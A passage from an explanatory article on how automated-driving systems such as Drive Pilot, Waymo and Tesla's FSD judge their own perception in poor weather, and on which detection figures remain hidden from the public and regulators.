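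The moisture sensor and the daylight rule assess driving conditions, not perception itself, so they can lead the system to overestimate or underestimate how well it perceives. Knowing that the road is wet does not establish how far the LiDAR can detect objects through the spray from a lorry ahead, and a lens may be dirty even when the road is dry. The approval authority has presumably examined how Drive Pilot checks its actual detection range, but the public cannot judge how well that check works.

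Waymo, which operates Level 4 robotaxis in several American cities, uses cameras, LiDAR and radar, along with devices that clean them. In 2022 it described how its vehicles measure rain and fog from their own sensor data, so that each one serves as a mobile weather station. An earlier Waymo safety report gives a sudden snowstorm as an example of a change that would make a vehicle stop safely and wait until conditions improve.

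Measuring fog at the vehicle is better than relying on a forecast, since fog can differ from one street to the next. But the limits depend on the detector and the view, as the ALONSO tests showed. Waymo may well have established these limits for its own networks, but it has not published the thresholds at which its vehicles slow down or stop.

Waymo publishes crash rates per mile, which are useful evidence about its driving as a whole. They cannot measure how well its vehicles recognise poor perception, because other sensors may prevent a crash after the monitor has failed, and a fleet that stays parked in dense fog adds no foggy miles.

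### What outsiders cannot check

The missed-alarm rate, the false-alarm rate and the time from degradation to detection are not public for any of these systems. NHTSA may obtain these figures for Tesla through the FSD investigation, but its rules allow a company to claim confidentiality for business information and file a redacted version for the public. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three further deaths in crashes where Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly in use, and describes how redactions also limit what the public can learn from federal crash records. Without the details, outsiders cannot tell whether poor visibility contributed to these crashes.

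An independent laboratory could test some of this without the manufacturer's help. It could drive a car towards a dummy vehicle in artificial fog, or towards a strong lamp placed to imitate a low sun, and time the alert. This would show when the driver receives a warning, but not whether the software had detected the problem earlier. The laboratory would have to repeat the test after every software update, since a manufacturer can change an alarm threshold without announcing it.
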